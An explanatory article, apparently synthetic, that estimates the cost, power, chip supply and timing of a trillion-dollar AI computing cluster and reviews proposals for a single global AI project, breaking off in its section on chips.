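# A trillion-dollar AI computing cluster or a single global AI project: feasibility, control, safety and fair access

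## What are a trillion-dollar cluster and a single global AI project?

A trillion-dollar cluster is a set of AI chips, networked to work on one job, that would cost about one trillion US dollars to build, including its buildings and power equipment. A single global AI project is one organisation with the sole right, or the sole ability, to develop the most capable AI systems. Nobody has built such a cluster or founded such a project. Some forecasters expect such a cluster around 2030, and proposals for a single project go back at least to 2023. Either could exist without the other, but they are often discussed together because such an expensive cluster looks like something only one organisation could afford.

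### Chips, clusters and campuses

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed to do the large amounts of arithmetic that AI models require. Newer chips are faster than older ones, so analysts usually count mixed stocks in H100-equivalents, based on the H100 chip from the American company Nvidia. Computing capacity is called "compute". A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and analysts measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP.

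Developers build leading AI models on many thousands of chips networked into a cluster. A cluster usually occupies one campus, a group of data-centre buildings on a single site, but fast links can connect several sites into one cluster.

People in the industry tend to give the size of a campus in electricity, but the figure depends on what it includes. Situational Awareness' *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, the June 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that the trillion-dollar half of this topic comes from, gives the power draw of an H100 as 700 watts by itself and about 1,400 with its share of cooling, networking and storage. For a whole site, IT power is what the computing equipment draws, and facility power also includes cooling and losses. The largest sites are now measured in gigawatts, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

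The chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. To train a model, they run huge amounts of data through it, measure the error in its outputs, and adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) a little at a time. They must constantly exchange results during training, which is why they need a fast network. The trained parameters are called the model weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Running the model is called inference. Copies in Ohio and Osaka can answer users without exchanging results, so inference can be spread over many places far more easily than training.

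Developers want more compute both to train models and to run them. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and Aschenbrenner estimated that training compute was growing by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, a year. Besides the final training run, developers need chips for experiments, failed runs and smaller models, and every new customer adds to the demand for inference. OpenAI raised its spending plans in 2026 to give its models an edge over competitors, according to *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026). That September, an unnamed source told the New York Times that the company still felt badly short of compute, according to *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元* (鲍 and 张).

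That demand has limits. In November 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, one of the largest buyers, warned that several chipmakers were basing their plans on the same few developers buying from all of them, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*.

### Where the ideas came from

The idea of a single global project began with concerns about control, not cost. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed making one international body the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and banning training runs above a set amount of compute everywhere else. They worried that nobody could control artificial general intelligence (AGI) once competing companies had built it. AGI has no agreed definition; here it means AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. The paper does not address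 whether states would agree to the plan.

Talk of trillions began in February 2024, when the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Sam Altman was seeking as much as $7 trillion. Fortune (2024) calculated that this was 13 times the world's chip sales in 2023. The money was reportedly meant to expand the world's capacity to make AI chips (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman seeks $7 trillion for new AI chips*), although the figure has since been confused with the price of a cluster. HITB's *Sam Altman seeking trillions for AI chip fabrication from UAE, others* describes a pitch to investors, chipmakers and power providers, who would jointly pay for factories. Altman did not confirm the figure. When asked about it later that month in a conversation with the head of Intel, he avoided the question and granted only a "kernel of truth" (Fortune, 2024).

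Aschenbrenner's essay followed in June. He projected the growth of the largest training clusters to the end of the decade and arrived at a single cluster costing $1 trillion or more and using over a fifth of the electricity the United States produces. He thought AGI would probably need only a cluster of about $100 billion or less, and that the trillion-dollar cluster might be for superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people. He also expected that several developers might own giant clusters at once. He suggested that the largest might take "a national consortium" to build, but this would not involve a ban on anyone else building one.

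In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI its top recommendation, as MeriTalk reported. Two of its members were still arguing for it to Axios (2025) the following February. The name refers to the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb, but the proposal is milder than the name suggests. In the passage quoted in *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, the commission asks for multiyear contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Funding several competing firms subsidises a race and does not by itself create a single project.

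### Four things that share a label

"Trillion-dollar" can describe the spending of a whole industry, one company's programme across many sites, or a single cluster. Writers often also apply the term to a project with exclusive rights. Some of these are much closer to existing than others.

The AI industry's total spending has already reached a trillion dollars, or nearly so, depending on how it is counted. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026 and expect to spend $720–740 billion for the year. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) gives a slightly lower $207 billion for the quarter, up from $113 billion a year earlier. Fitzgerald's figures cover all capital spending, so the AI share is smaller, but they also leave out every other company. *Big tech spends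 more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) reports that big technology firms' cumulative spending on AI infrastructure had passed $1 trillion by the end of July. Spending may next reach a trillion in a single year. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that Bank of America estimates the large cloud companies' 2027 capital spending at up to $1,163 billion. Aschenbrenner had guessed that worldwide AI investment could pass $1 trillion a year by 2027. This part of his forecast has held up well so far, but it is little evidence of whether any single cluster will cost that much.

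Alphabet, Google's parent, has disclosed future commitments of more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times the figure a year earlier, according to Capital's *Giganții tehnologici au angajat peste 3.000 de miliarde de dolari*, which draws on Bloomberg. Some of those contracts run for decades, and the sum includes energy and content licences, so it is not the price of Alphabet's machines.

OpenAI is the other candidate, and estimates of its compute spending differ. It told investors in February 2026 to expect a compute bill of around $600 billion, but a presentation from July put the bill at $856 billion, as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Hess gives $750 billion by 2030. The brokerage Bernstein counted only the deals OpenAI has disclosed and got $614 billion by 2030, provided every contract goes to plan, according to IT之家's *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030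 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*. Most of this spending is rent that OpenAI pays Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and others for machines those companies buy, so adding OpenAI's bill to its suppliers' capital spending counts many of the same chips twice.

Estimates of a single cluster's cost can also confuse renting with building. The $100 million that people used to quote for training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, was roughly the cost of renting the chips for the months of the run. Aschenbrenner estimated that building the cluster cost $500 million. He took the equivalent of 10,000 H100s at about $25,000 each, or $250 million, and doubled it because chips are about half the cost of a cluster, with the rest going on buildings, power, cooling and networking. A trillion-dollar cluster would cost two thousand times as much to build.

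No trillion-dollar cluster exists, and nothing now running is close. The largest AI data centre that researchers know of is Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which draws on satellite images and permits. It belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which has moved into AI. Epoch AI's site-by-site data cover an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, so they could omit a somewhat larger site but are very unlikely to omit one costing a trillion dollars. SpaceX planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times. The same article puts 2027 investment in the Colossus sites at $278 billion. That figure needs confirmation, and even if correct it is little more than a quarter of a trillion dollars. Linking many campuses would not close the gap today either, because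 a trillion dollars is about four and a half years of Amazon's entire capital budget at its 2026 rate, and Amazon spends the most of the four companies.

Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for power every ten months since mid-2024. The difference is consistent with newer chips doing more work per watt.

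Several companies compete to build frontier AI (the most capable systems at a given time), and no law or treaty gives any project exclusive rights to the work. A project with such rights would not need a trillion dollars to begin. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted their consortium to start with experiments on the largest models of the day, such as GPT-4, and Aschenbrenner estimates that a cluster for that cost half a billion dollars. The consortium would be the only project because everyone else would be banned from building frontier AI. A company could also end up alone at the frontier without a ban, by outspending its rivals until they gave up, and then the size of the cluster would matter a great deal.

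### Places and deciders

Large stocks of AI computing differ in how much of the computing is in one place and in how few organizations decide what runs on it. These two properties can vary separately, which gives four combinations.

| | One body decides | Several bodies decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **One site** | The consortium as first proposed, with one secure facility | A giant campus rented out to rival developers |
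| **Many sites** | One owner with a chain of campuses, such as SpaceX | The AI industry as a whole today |

The consortium proposal fits two of these categories. Its main text describes a single facility, but Hausenloy and colleagues also allow for a network of fewer than ten coordinated labs, which would keep the monopoly but not the single site. The Manhattan Project worked this way, with its main sites in New Mexico, Tennessee and Washington State under one command.

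SpaceX shows the same pattern without a monopoly. In *Elon Musk Says SpaceX Will Build More AI Computing Power*, Barrientos reports that Musk is "highly confident" the company can build 10 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2027, spread over multiple sites. That is a target, and the data centres will need chips and power connections before they can run. SpaceX may also lease part of the capacity to outside customers, in which case the sites would still have one owner but several companies would decide what to train there.

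The combination people most easily overlook is a single enormous campus whose landlord rents separate halls to competing developers. One power failure or one missile could stop them all, but no tenant could tell another what to train. The landlord could switch them off but could not direct their research. The gigawatt-scale site at Abilene, Texas, is a partial example. S&P Global (2025) lists Oracle, OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank as partners in the venture building it, with no rival developers among them.

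OpenAI's programme is hard to classify because its compute is spread across many sites owned by several other companies. Judged by ownership, it is dispersed. But OpenAI alone decides which models to train on the capacity it rents, at least for as long as the owners honour their contracts.

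## How much computing would a trillion dollars buy?

At 2025 and 2026 prices, a trillion dollars would buy a cluster that draws roughly 17 to 33 gigawatts and holds about 30 million H100-equivalents. In 2024, Aschenbrenner projected 100 gigawatts and 100 million H100-equivalents for 2030. His electricity figure was probably too high by a factor of three or more, but his computing figure may still turn out roughly right, because chips should keep improving until 2030 while the price of a gigawatt has hardly moved.

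### The 2024 projection

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner started from the cluster that trained GPT-4 and projected that training compute would keep growing tenfold every two years until the end of the decade.

| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 (GPT-4) | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 megawatts |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 megawatts |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 gigawatt |
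| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts |

He called these rough back-of-the-envelope numbers, and they rest on two assumptions about chips.

The first is that computing gets cheaper. Between 2022 and 2030, the computing in the table grows 10,000-fold and the cost only 2,000-fold, so each unit of computing becomes five times cheaper. Aschenbrenner assumed that the computing a dollar buys would improve by about 35% a year. Over eight years, that compounds to an elevenfold improvement, which would bring the cluster's cost to about $450 billion, so his trillion-dollar figure leaves some margin. He expected data centres to get more expensive because developers would have to build new power plants instead of drawing on old ones.

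The second assumption is that computing does not get much more energy-efficient. Every row of the table assumes one kilowatt of facility power per H100-equivalent, rounded down from his figure of 1,400 watts for an H100. He thought later gains in computing per watt would be limited. At one kilowatt each, 100 million H100-equivalents need 100 gigawatts. Over a year, that is 876 terawatt-hours, compared with about 4,250 terawatt-hours for all US electricity production.

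Together, these assumptions imply that a gigawatt of data centre becomes five times cheaper by 2030. The cost falls from $50 billion per gigawatt for the 2022 cluster ($500 million for 10 megawatts) to $10 billion per gigawatt for the 2030 cluster ($1 trillion for 100 gigawatts). Aschenbrenner gave no argument for this drop, which occurs only because he assumed that computing per dollar would improve while computing per watt stayed fixed.

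### What a gigawatt costs

Later estimates range from about $30 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, partly because the gigawatt can refer to different measures of power. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, uses server power as well as IT power and facility power. Server power covers the machines that hold the AI chips but not the switches and management computers that connect them.

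Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for IT hardware. The December 2026 version of its *Methodology* gives $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for buildings, land and utility works. Almost all of the 14% difference comes from the change of unit. Epoch AI multiplies server power by 1.14 to get IT power, and $44 billion divided by 1.14 is a little under $39 billion. The cost per gigawatt of facility power is about $30 billion in both versions.

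Bernstein put the cost at $35 billion per gigawatt, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Nvidia had told investors $50–60 billion. Bernstein attributes the difference to Nvidia having future chips in mind, which will cost more per rack and per gigawatt. Neither figure comes with a definition of the gigawatt, but we can roughly infer Bernstein's. It priced a rack of 72 Nvidia chips at $5.9 million, so $35 billion would buy about 5,900 racks, or one for every 169 kilowatts. Epoch AI's estimates for the first chips at Colossus 2, which are of the same generation, imply 156 kilowatts of IT power per 72 chips. Bernstein's gigawatt is therefore closer to IT power than to facility power.

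| Estimate | Power counted | Cost per gigawatt | Gigawatts for $1 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Situational Awareness, for 2030 | facility | $10 billion | 100 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | facility | $30 billion | 33 |
| Bernstein, 2025 | probably near IT | $35 billion | 29 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | IT | $38 billion | 26 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | server | $44 billion | 23 |
| Nvidia, 2025 | unspecified | $50–60 billion | 17–20 |

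Epoch AI's three rows describe nearly the same cluster, with power measured at different points. Aschenbrenner's figure of $10 billion per gigawatt is best compared with the facility row, which makes it too low by a factor of about three. At that price, a developer could pay for the buildings, land and utility works but would have almost nothing left for chips.

Bernstein estimated that Nvidia's gross profit makes up about 29% of all spending on an AI data centre, which would be $290 billion of the trillion. It also estimated that the same money would buy nearly 19% more racks if they used custom chips from a supplier with lower margins. Google and Amazon already use chips they designed themselves, so they might get more for a trillion dollars than a buyer who depends on Nvidia.

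Aschenbrenner's estimate differs from the later ones because the cost of AI chips per watt has stayed almost flat. Epoch AI relies on this when it applies one price per watt to every generation of hardware. Its 2025 study of AI supercomputers also supports it, finding that the hardware cost and power needs of the leading systems both doubled every year, so the ratio between them did not change. Both findings come from the same organisation and partly from modelled costs, so they are not independent. But if they hold, a chip generation that makes computing five times cheaper also cuts the power it needs by a factor of about five, and Aschenbrenner should have let both the cost and the power of a given amount of computing fall.

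With that correction, his trillion-dollar cluster of 100 million H100-equivalents would need about 33 gigawatts of facility power. Running at full power all year, it would use about 7% of the electricity the United States generates, rather than more than 20%, though even that much would be hard to find.

It is less certain that a trillion dollars will buy 100 million H100-equivalents by 2030. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a page that tracks that site's construction, puts the site's capacity at 1.1 million H100-equivalents and its cost at $35.8 billion in June 2026. At that price, about $32,000 per H100-equivalent, a trillion dollars would buy 31 million. The price would have to fall to $10,000 to reach Aschenbrenner's figure.

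In the supercomputer study, computing grew 2.5-fold a year while cost doubled, so computing per dollar rose 25% a year. Four more years at that rate would raise the 31 million to about 76 million. Progress seems faster in the single-site records since 2024, where computing capacity has doubled every seven months and power every ten, so computing per watt has improved by about 43% a year. If cost per watt stays flat, four years at that rate would give about 130 million. Both figures are loose extrapolations from short series, but 100 million falls between them.

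### The largest sites

The table below gives the five largest AI data centres by IT power, as Epoch AI estimated them at the end of November 2026. The costs are calculated at $38 billion per gigawatt.

| Site | Owner | IT power | H100-equivalents | Approximate cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX | 1,246 megawatts | 1,475,000 | $47 billion |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 megawatts | 818,000 | $39 billion |
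| Abilene | Oracle | 824 megawatts | 1,019,000 | $31 billion |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 megawatts | 770,000 | $26 billion |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 megawatts | 769,000 | $24 billion |

The largest site is worth less than $50 billion. The 99 sites that Epoch AI covers together have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, which at the same price comes to about $600 billion. A trillion-dollar cluster would be bigger than all of them combined, though they hold only about half of the world's AI computing.

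The order depends on the measure. New Carlisle draws more power than Abilene but does less computing, because its chips do less work per watt. The order also changes quickly. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, from early November, New Carlisle was still first by power and Colossus 2 was second with 946 megawatts. Epoch AI often infers IT power from the cooling equipment visible on a site and expects its estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time, so sites next to each other in the table could easily be in the wrong order.

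The largest site now under construction is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which Epoch AI expects to reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. That would cost about $86 billion at the same price per gigawatt. Epoch AI expects New Carlisle to reach 1,925 megawatts that year, OpenAI's New Mexico site 1,750 and Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana 1,632. It includes planned sites only once construction has begun and completion looks likely. In practice this limits its forecasts to two or three years ahead, so they cannot show what the largest site will be in 2030.

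The 2026 row of Aschenbrenner's table (a million H100-equivalents, one gigawatt, tens of billions of dollars) describes Colossus 2 well. The 2028 row has 10 million H100-equivalents and 10 gigawatts, but no site in Epoch AI's data will have much more than a third of that. Developers could still reach the 2028 figures by linking several campuses into one cluster, which Aschenbrenner did not rule out.

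### A slower year ahead

Epoch AI estimated that computing capacity doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3-fold a year, by fitting a trend to only ten record-setting observations, starting with a Google site that had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024. To test how much errors in its estimates matter, it randomly varied the sizes and dates a thousand times and refitted the trend each time. Most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year, which correspond to doubling every ten months and about every five months.

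When Epoch AI published this trend in June 2026, it expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when two new sites, Hyperion and a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would bring the record back to the trend. Colossus 2 has kept growing since then, and Epoch AI projects that it will reach 1.8 million H100-equivalents and $58 billion early in 2027. So the record may grow more before the new sites arrive than first expected.

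But the catch-up has become more doubtful. At the end of October, Epoch AI cut its projection for Cedar Rapids from 3.7 million H100-equivalents to 2.3 million, according to *AI data centers updates*, its log of changes to its data. If the trend held, the record would reach about 4.6 million by November 2027, when Cedar Rapids was due to set it.

Schedules have slipped too. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to pass one gigawatt of facility power in February 2026, but its later records show the site well short of that in April and past it by June. Epoch also expected Microsoft to finish the Wisconsin campus in September 2027, and now expects the second quarter of 2028. Delays of this size matter little for a ten-year trend, but each one puts actual growth a good part of a doubling behind a forecast that depends on doubling every seven or ten months.

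### The Ohio campus

One planned campus would be far larger than anything in Epoch AI's ranking. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would lease about 8 gigawatts of IT power for 20 years at the PORTS-Pike Technology Campus in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, a subsidiary of SoftBank, will build, own and operate the data centre. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028, largely on existing grid connections, and the full build-out to take until 2032. The first phase would be about as large as Abilene is now.

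The campus's size is often given as 10 gigawatts. Newsday, citing the US Energy Department, described a 10-gigawatt data centre with up to 10 gigawatts of new generation, including 9.2 gigawatts from natural gas. OpenAI's figure of 8 gigawatts covers only the computing equipment. The larger figure is 1.25 times the smaller, which is about the difference that cooling and electrical losses would make. Epoch AI assumes that a data centre's total power is 1.2 times that of its computing equipment for the big cloud companies and 1.4 times for most others.

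SB Energy plans to spend separately on the power supply, with $33 billion for generation and $4.2 billion for transmission lines (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). If the $33 billion pays for the 9.2 gigawatts of gas, that is $3.6 billion per gigawatt. Aschenbrenner had allowed about $1 billion per gigawatt for gas plants, so this part of his budget was too low as well.

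Most of that generation is still a long way off. According to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*, the plant now going through approval would generate up to about 2 gigawatts. The developer wants to start building it in early 2027 and produce the first power in the third quarter of 2028. The transmission plan includes about 50 miles of new high-voltage line and still needs approval from Ohio's power siting board. In July the state's environmental agency found a water-quality application for the project incomplete and asked for more information on wetlands and endangered species. OpenAI makes the development conditional on infrastructure, permits, environmental reviews and financing.

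OpenAI did not disclose what the campus will cost, so any total is an estimate. Eight gigawatts of IT power would cost $304 billion at Epoch AI's price of $38 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI notes that its cost model assumes a site that takes all its power from the grid, so adding the power plants and transmission lines brings the total to about $340 billion. The total would be about $320 billion at Bernstein's price per gigawatt, and between $440 billion and $520 billion at Nvidia's. These estimates use published prices and don't allow for overruns or for changes in the price of chips by 2032. Nelson, in *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease at Nvidia-Backed Data Center Development in Pike County*, cites a New York Times report that the build-out could cost as much as $500 billion, which is near the top of the range. A trillion dollars would buy two or three such campuses, including their power plants.

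Spending on the Ohio campus might approach a trillion dollars over its life. Nvidia, its only supplier of AI chips, expects to sell about $150–200 billion of equipment for each generation of machines installed there, according to DataCenterNews. If OpenAI replaced the machines every five years, a 20-year lease would cover four generations, or $600–800 billion of Nvidia's products. The campus would still not be a trillion-dollar cluster, because the four generations would not all run at the same time.

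### When a trillion-dollar site might arrive

One way to estimate when a trillion-dollar site could be built is to extrapolate from Colossus 2, the largest site today. It cost about $47 billion at Epoch AI's price per gigawatt, so a trillion-dollar site would have to be 21 times larger, or 4.4 doublings. On Epoch AI's figures, the record for IT power at one site doubles every ten months. If that continues and cost per watt stays flat, the largest site would cost a trillion dollars after 44 months, in mid-2030, and have about 26 gigawatts of IT power.

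(The seven-month doubling would bring the date forward to mid-2029, but it measures computing, and computing gets cheaper every year. It cannot stand in for spending.)

The other way is to extend the cost trend in the 2025 supercomputer study, which covers about 500 systems built since 2019. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* reports the study's main projection, a leading system that costs about $200 billion, and Epoch AI estimates that this system would need 9 gigawatts of power in 2030. In the study, the cost of leading systems doubles every year. Going from $200 billion to a trillion takes 2.3 more doublings, which gives a date of 2032. The study counted only hardware costs, and including the buildings would bring the date forward by about half a year.

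The two dates differ partly because of the growth rates. If cost doubled every twelve months instead of every ten, starting from today's Colossus 2, a trillion-dollar site would arrive in spring 2031 rather than mid-2030. The rest of the difference comes from the starting points. Extending the study's trend back from $200 billion in 2030 gives about $12.5 billion of hardware in the leading system of 2026, but Colossus 2 already has about $32 billion. The industry has built faster since 2024 than it did on average over the years in the study, and the mid-2030 date depends on the industry keeping up that pace for nearly four more years.

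Plans for individual sites suggest that the record for power will not keep doubling every ten months. If it did, it would reach about 4 gigawatts by the spring of 2028, but the largest site that Epoch AI expects by then, the Wisconsin campus, would have a little over half of that. If the record doubled every ten months from the Wisconsin campus's level, the largest site would cost a trillion dollars in spring 2031.

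Even that is probably too early for a single site. A 26-gigawatt campus would be more than three times the size of the one in Ohio, which isn't due to be finished until 2032 even though it has a tenant, a chip supplier and federal backing. If Ohio is finished on time and is then the largest site in the world, the record would be roughly $340–520 billion, one to one and a half doublings short of a trillion. That suggests a single site would reach a trillion dollars in late 2033 or 2034. A much larger campus announced next year could prove this wrong, but to open in 2030 it would have to be built faster than any site of comparable size is planned to be. A cluster spread over several linked campuses could reach a trillion dollars sooner, since no single place would have to supply all the power.

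## Could enough power and chips be found?

A trillion-dollar cluster could probably get enough power and chips by the early 2030s, but is unlikely to get them by 2030 unless a government gives it priority over other buyers. Gas turbines would probably run short first, because natural gas is plentiful and chip production is growing much faster than turbine production.

Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power leaves out the cost of power plants, which a site this large would almost certainly have to build. Adding them at the Ohio campus's prices raises the total to about $43 billion per gigawatt, so a trillion dollars would buy about 23 gigawatts of IT power. The site would need close to 30 gigawatts of generating capacity to cover cooling and losses as well. If it used the kind of chips now at Colossus 2, it would have the computing power of about 28 million H100s.

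### The gas argument

Thirty gigawatts drawn all year would be about 6% of US electricity generation. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argued that natural gas could quickly supply even the 100 gigawatts he expected a trillion-dollar cluster to need.

He calculated that the Marcellus and Utica shales around Pennsylvania, which were producing about 36 billion cubic feet of gas a day, could supply just under 150 gigawatts with simple generators. Combined-cycle plants, which also make electricity from the turbines' exhaust heat, could generate 250 gigawatts from the same gas. He estimated that 100 gigawatts would take about 1,200 new wells, each producing 10 million cubic feet a day. One rig drills about three wells a month, so 40 extra rigs could drill them in ten months. He estimated that the power plants would cost about $100 billion and said that a combined-cycle plant takes about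 two years to build.

Some of his drilling arithmetic is wrong, though not by enough to matter. By his own conversion rates, the 12 billion cubic feet a day from 1,200 wells would run only 50 gigawatts of simple generators or 83 gigawatts of combined-cycle plant. The full 100 gigawatts would need between 1,440 and 2,400 wells. He also thought that two new wells a month would replace the gas the cluster burned. But he assumes each well produces 20 billion cubic feet over its lifetime, and the cluster would burn at least 14 billion a day, so it would need at least 22 new wells a month. Drilling them would take seven or eight rigs instead of one. The Marcellus had about 80 rigs in 2019, so drillers could still manage it, and a 30-gigawatt cluster would need less than a third as many wells.

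Aschenbrenner's calculation leaves out pipelines. In November 2026, Ohio approved an 800-megawatt gas plant for a data centre at Ashville, but the plant still needs a pipeline, which requires separate approval, according to Cleanview's *Ohio Regulators Just Approved a Data Center Gas Plant*. A smaller proposed plant in Ohio, at 430 megawatts, would need 24 miles of new pipe, according to Farm and Dairy's *Ohio approves two major natural gas power plants for data centers*.

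The power plants are a bigger problem for his argument than the gas. At the Ohio campus's $3.6 billion per gigawatt, 30 gigawatts would cost $108 billion, more than he allowed for all 100 gigawatts. Recent inflation explains only part of the higher cost. Bye's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?*, whose figures date from around the start of 2025, already cites an Epoch AI estimate of about $3.5 billion for a gas plant able to power a one-gigawatt data centre.

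### The turbine queue

A buyer with $108 billion would still have to wait for turbines. GE Vernova of the United States is one of three companies worldwide that make the gas turbines AI developers depend on, according to Bloomberg Government's *GE Vernova and Trump Team in Talks on Making More Gas Turbines* (2026). The others are Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi of Japan. The table shows their position in mid-2026, mostly from Jaffe's *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (2026).

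| Maker | Ordered or reserved | Yearly output | Delivery of a new order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GE Vernova | 116 gigawatts | 20 gigawatts, planned to reach 30 in 2030 | 2031 |
| Siemens Energy | 69 gigawatts | 15–16 gigawatts | after about three years |
| Mitsubishi | 32–35 gigawatts | due to double from its 2024 level | no date given |

One cluster would take about ten months of GE Vernova and Siemens Energy's combined output, and Aschenbrenner's 100 gigawatts would take nearly three years. These output figures are slightly high. Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) reports that GE Vernova shipped only 3 gigawatts in the second quarter, an annual rate of 12, and expected to reach an annual rate of 20 gigawatts in the third.

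The wait for gas turbines has grown longer even as output has risen. In January 2026 GE Vernova was sold out through 2028, about three years ahead, although it had raised production several times in the previous 16 months. By July it was taking reservations for 2031, according to Martucci's *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (2026). In December its chief executive, Scott Strazik, said he expected it to be effectively sold out through 2032 by the end of 2027, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*. That would be a five-year wait. He also said new contracts cost 10–20% more, like for like, than they had at the end of 2025.

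Some buyers in the queue may not take delivery. Of GE Vernova's 116 gigawatts, 63 were reservations and 53 were firm orders. Makers regularly charge tens of millions of dollars per gigawatt for a reservation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Softbank loses $3.7 billion on canceled AI data center gas turbine orders*, so reserving turbines for a 30-gigawatt cluster might cost between $300 million and $3 billion. SoftBank reserved more than 13 gigawatts because it expected shortages, then lost $3.7 billion when it cancelled its remaining reservations and unwound some contracts that had gone beyond the reservation stage.

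If many buyers were speculating in this way, the queue could shrink quickly. It had shown little sign of shrinking by December, when GE Vernova raised its forecast for fourth-quarter contracts from at least 13 gigawatts to between 15 and 20. SoftBank also kept its contract for slightly less than 8 gigawatts at the Ohio campus. GE Vernova has collected more than half of that contract's value and expects to ship most of the equipment from 2028 or 2029.

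After delivery, someone still has to build the plant. Bye's example of fast construction is the 3.6-gigawatt West County Energy Center in Florida, which took five years from permit to completion. A 30-gigawatt cluster would need eight plants of that size, and Americans had built only one other comparable facility in 25 years. Mint's *How a trade deal With Japan could change the face of US* reports that Japan has approved government loans for three much larger gas plants, in Ohio, Texas and Pennsylvania, each of which would break the US size record if it opened today.

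Developers can avoid part of the queue by using smaller machines. The Ashville plant will run on 66 gas engines and eight turbines. At the same average output per machine, 30 gigawatts would take nearly 2,800 machines, which would need a lot of maintenance but is perhaps not impossible. So far this approach has worked at a much smaller scale. All the on-site gas plants that Ohio has permitted for data centres total 3.5 gigawatts.

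No alternative to gas looks ready to supply 30 gigawatts by 2030. A new nuclear plant takes over a decade to build in the United States. Reopening Three Mile Island would supply 835 megawatts, and Bye counts perhaps three other closed plants suitable for reopening. She expects the first small modular reactors around 2030 at the earliest.

Solar power needs batteries for the night and for bad weather. Bye conservatively allows for ten hours of storage, which for 30 gigawatts would cost about $35 billion at December 2024 prices. A trillion-dollar project could afford that, but ten hours of storage won't last through several dark days. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, also told Bye that battery supply would limit any project on this scale.

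### Lines and transformers

A cluster with its own power plants can avoid most of the wait for the grid. The two plants that Ohio approved in November, for example, will have no grid connection. Transmission lines typically take around ten years to build, according to Bye, because every landowner and authority along the route must agree. Holdouts among 1,700 landowners have stalled one line between Kansas and Indiana for over a decade. When developers asked for gigawatts in one place, a utility spokesperson said that some US sites could take one gigawatt but that finding a site for five "would take some work". Some regions have since halted new data centres because their grids and power plants are at their limits, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Stromhunger*.

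Every site still needs transformers to step the voltage down for the computers. Judging by order books, these are scarce too, but less so than turbines. Siemens Energy's orders of all kinds have reached €164 billion, nearly four years of revenue, and turbines and grid equipment have driven much of its growth, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *4,1 Milliarden Euro*. GE Vernova expects its prices for electrical equipment to rise by a high single-digit percentage in 2026, less than its turbine prices. It also expects the factories it acquired with Prolec, a transformer maker, to produce much more in 2028. A buyer who orders transformers and turbines together would probably receive the transformers first.

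### Chips, packaging and memory

Chip supply is harder to judge because chipmakers' capacity figures are older and production has changed quickly. Scaling up from the sites Epoch AI tracks gives about 36 gigawatts of IT power worldwide, so a trillion-dollar cluster would be about two-thirds as large as everything now running. A frontier training run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*.

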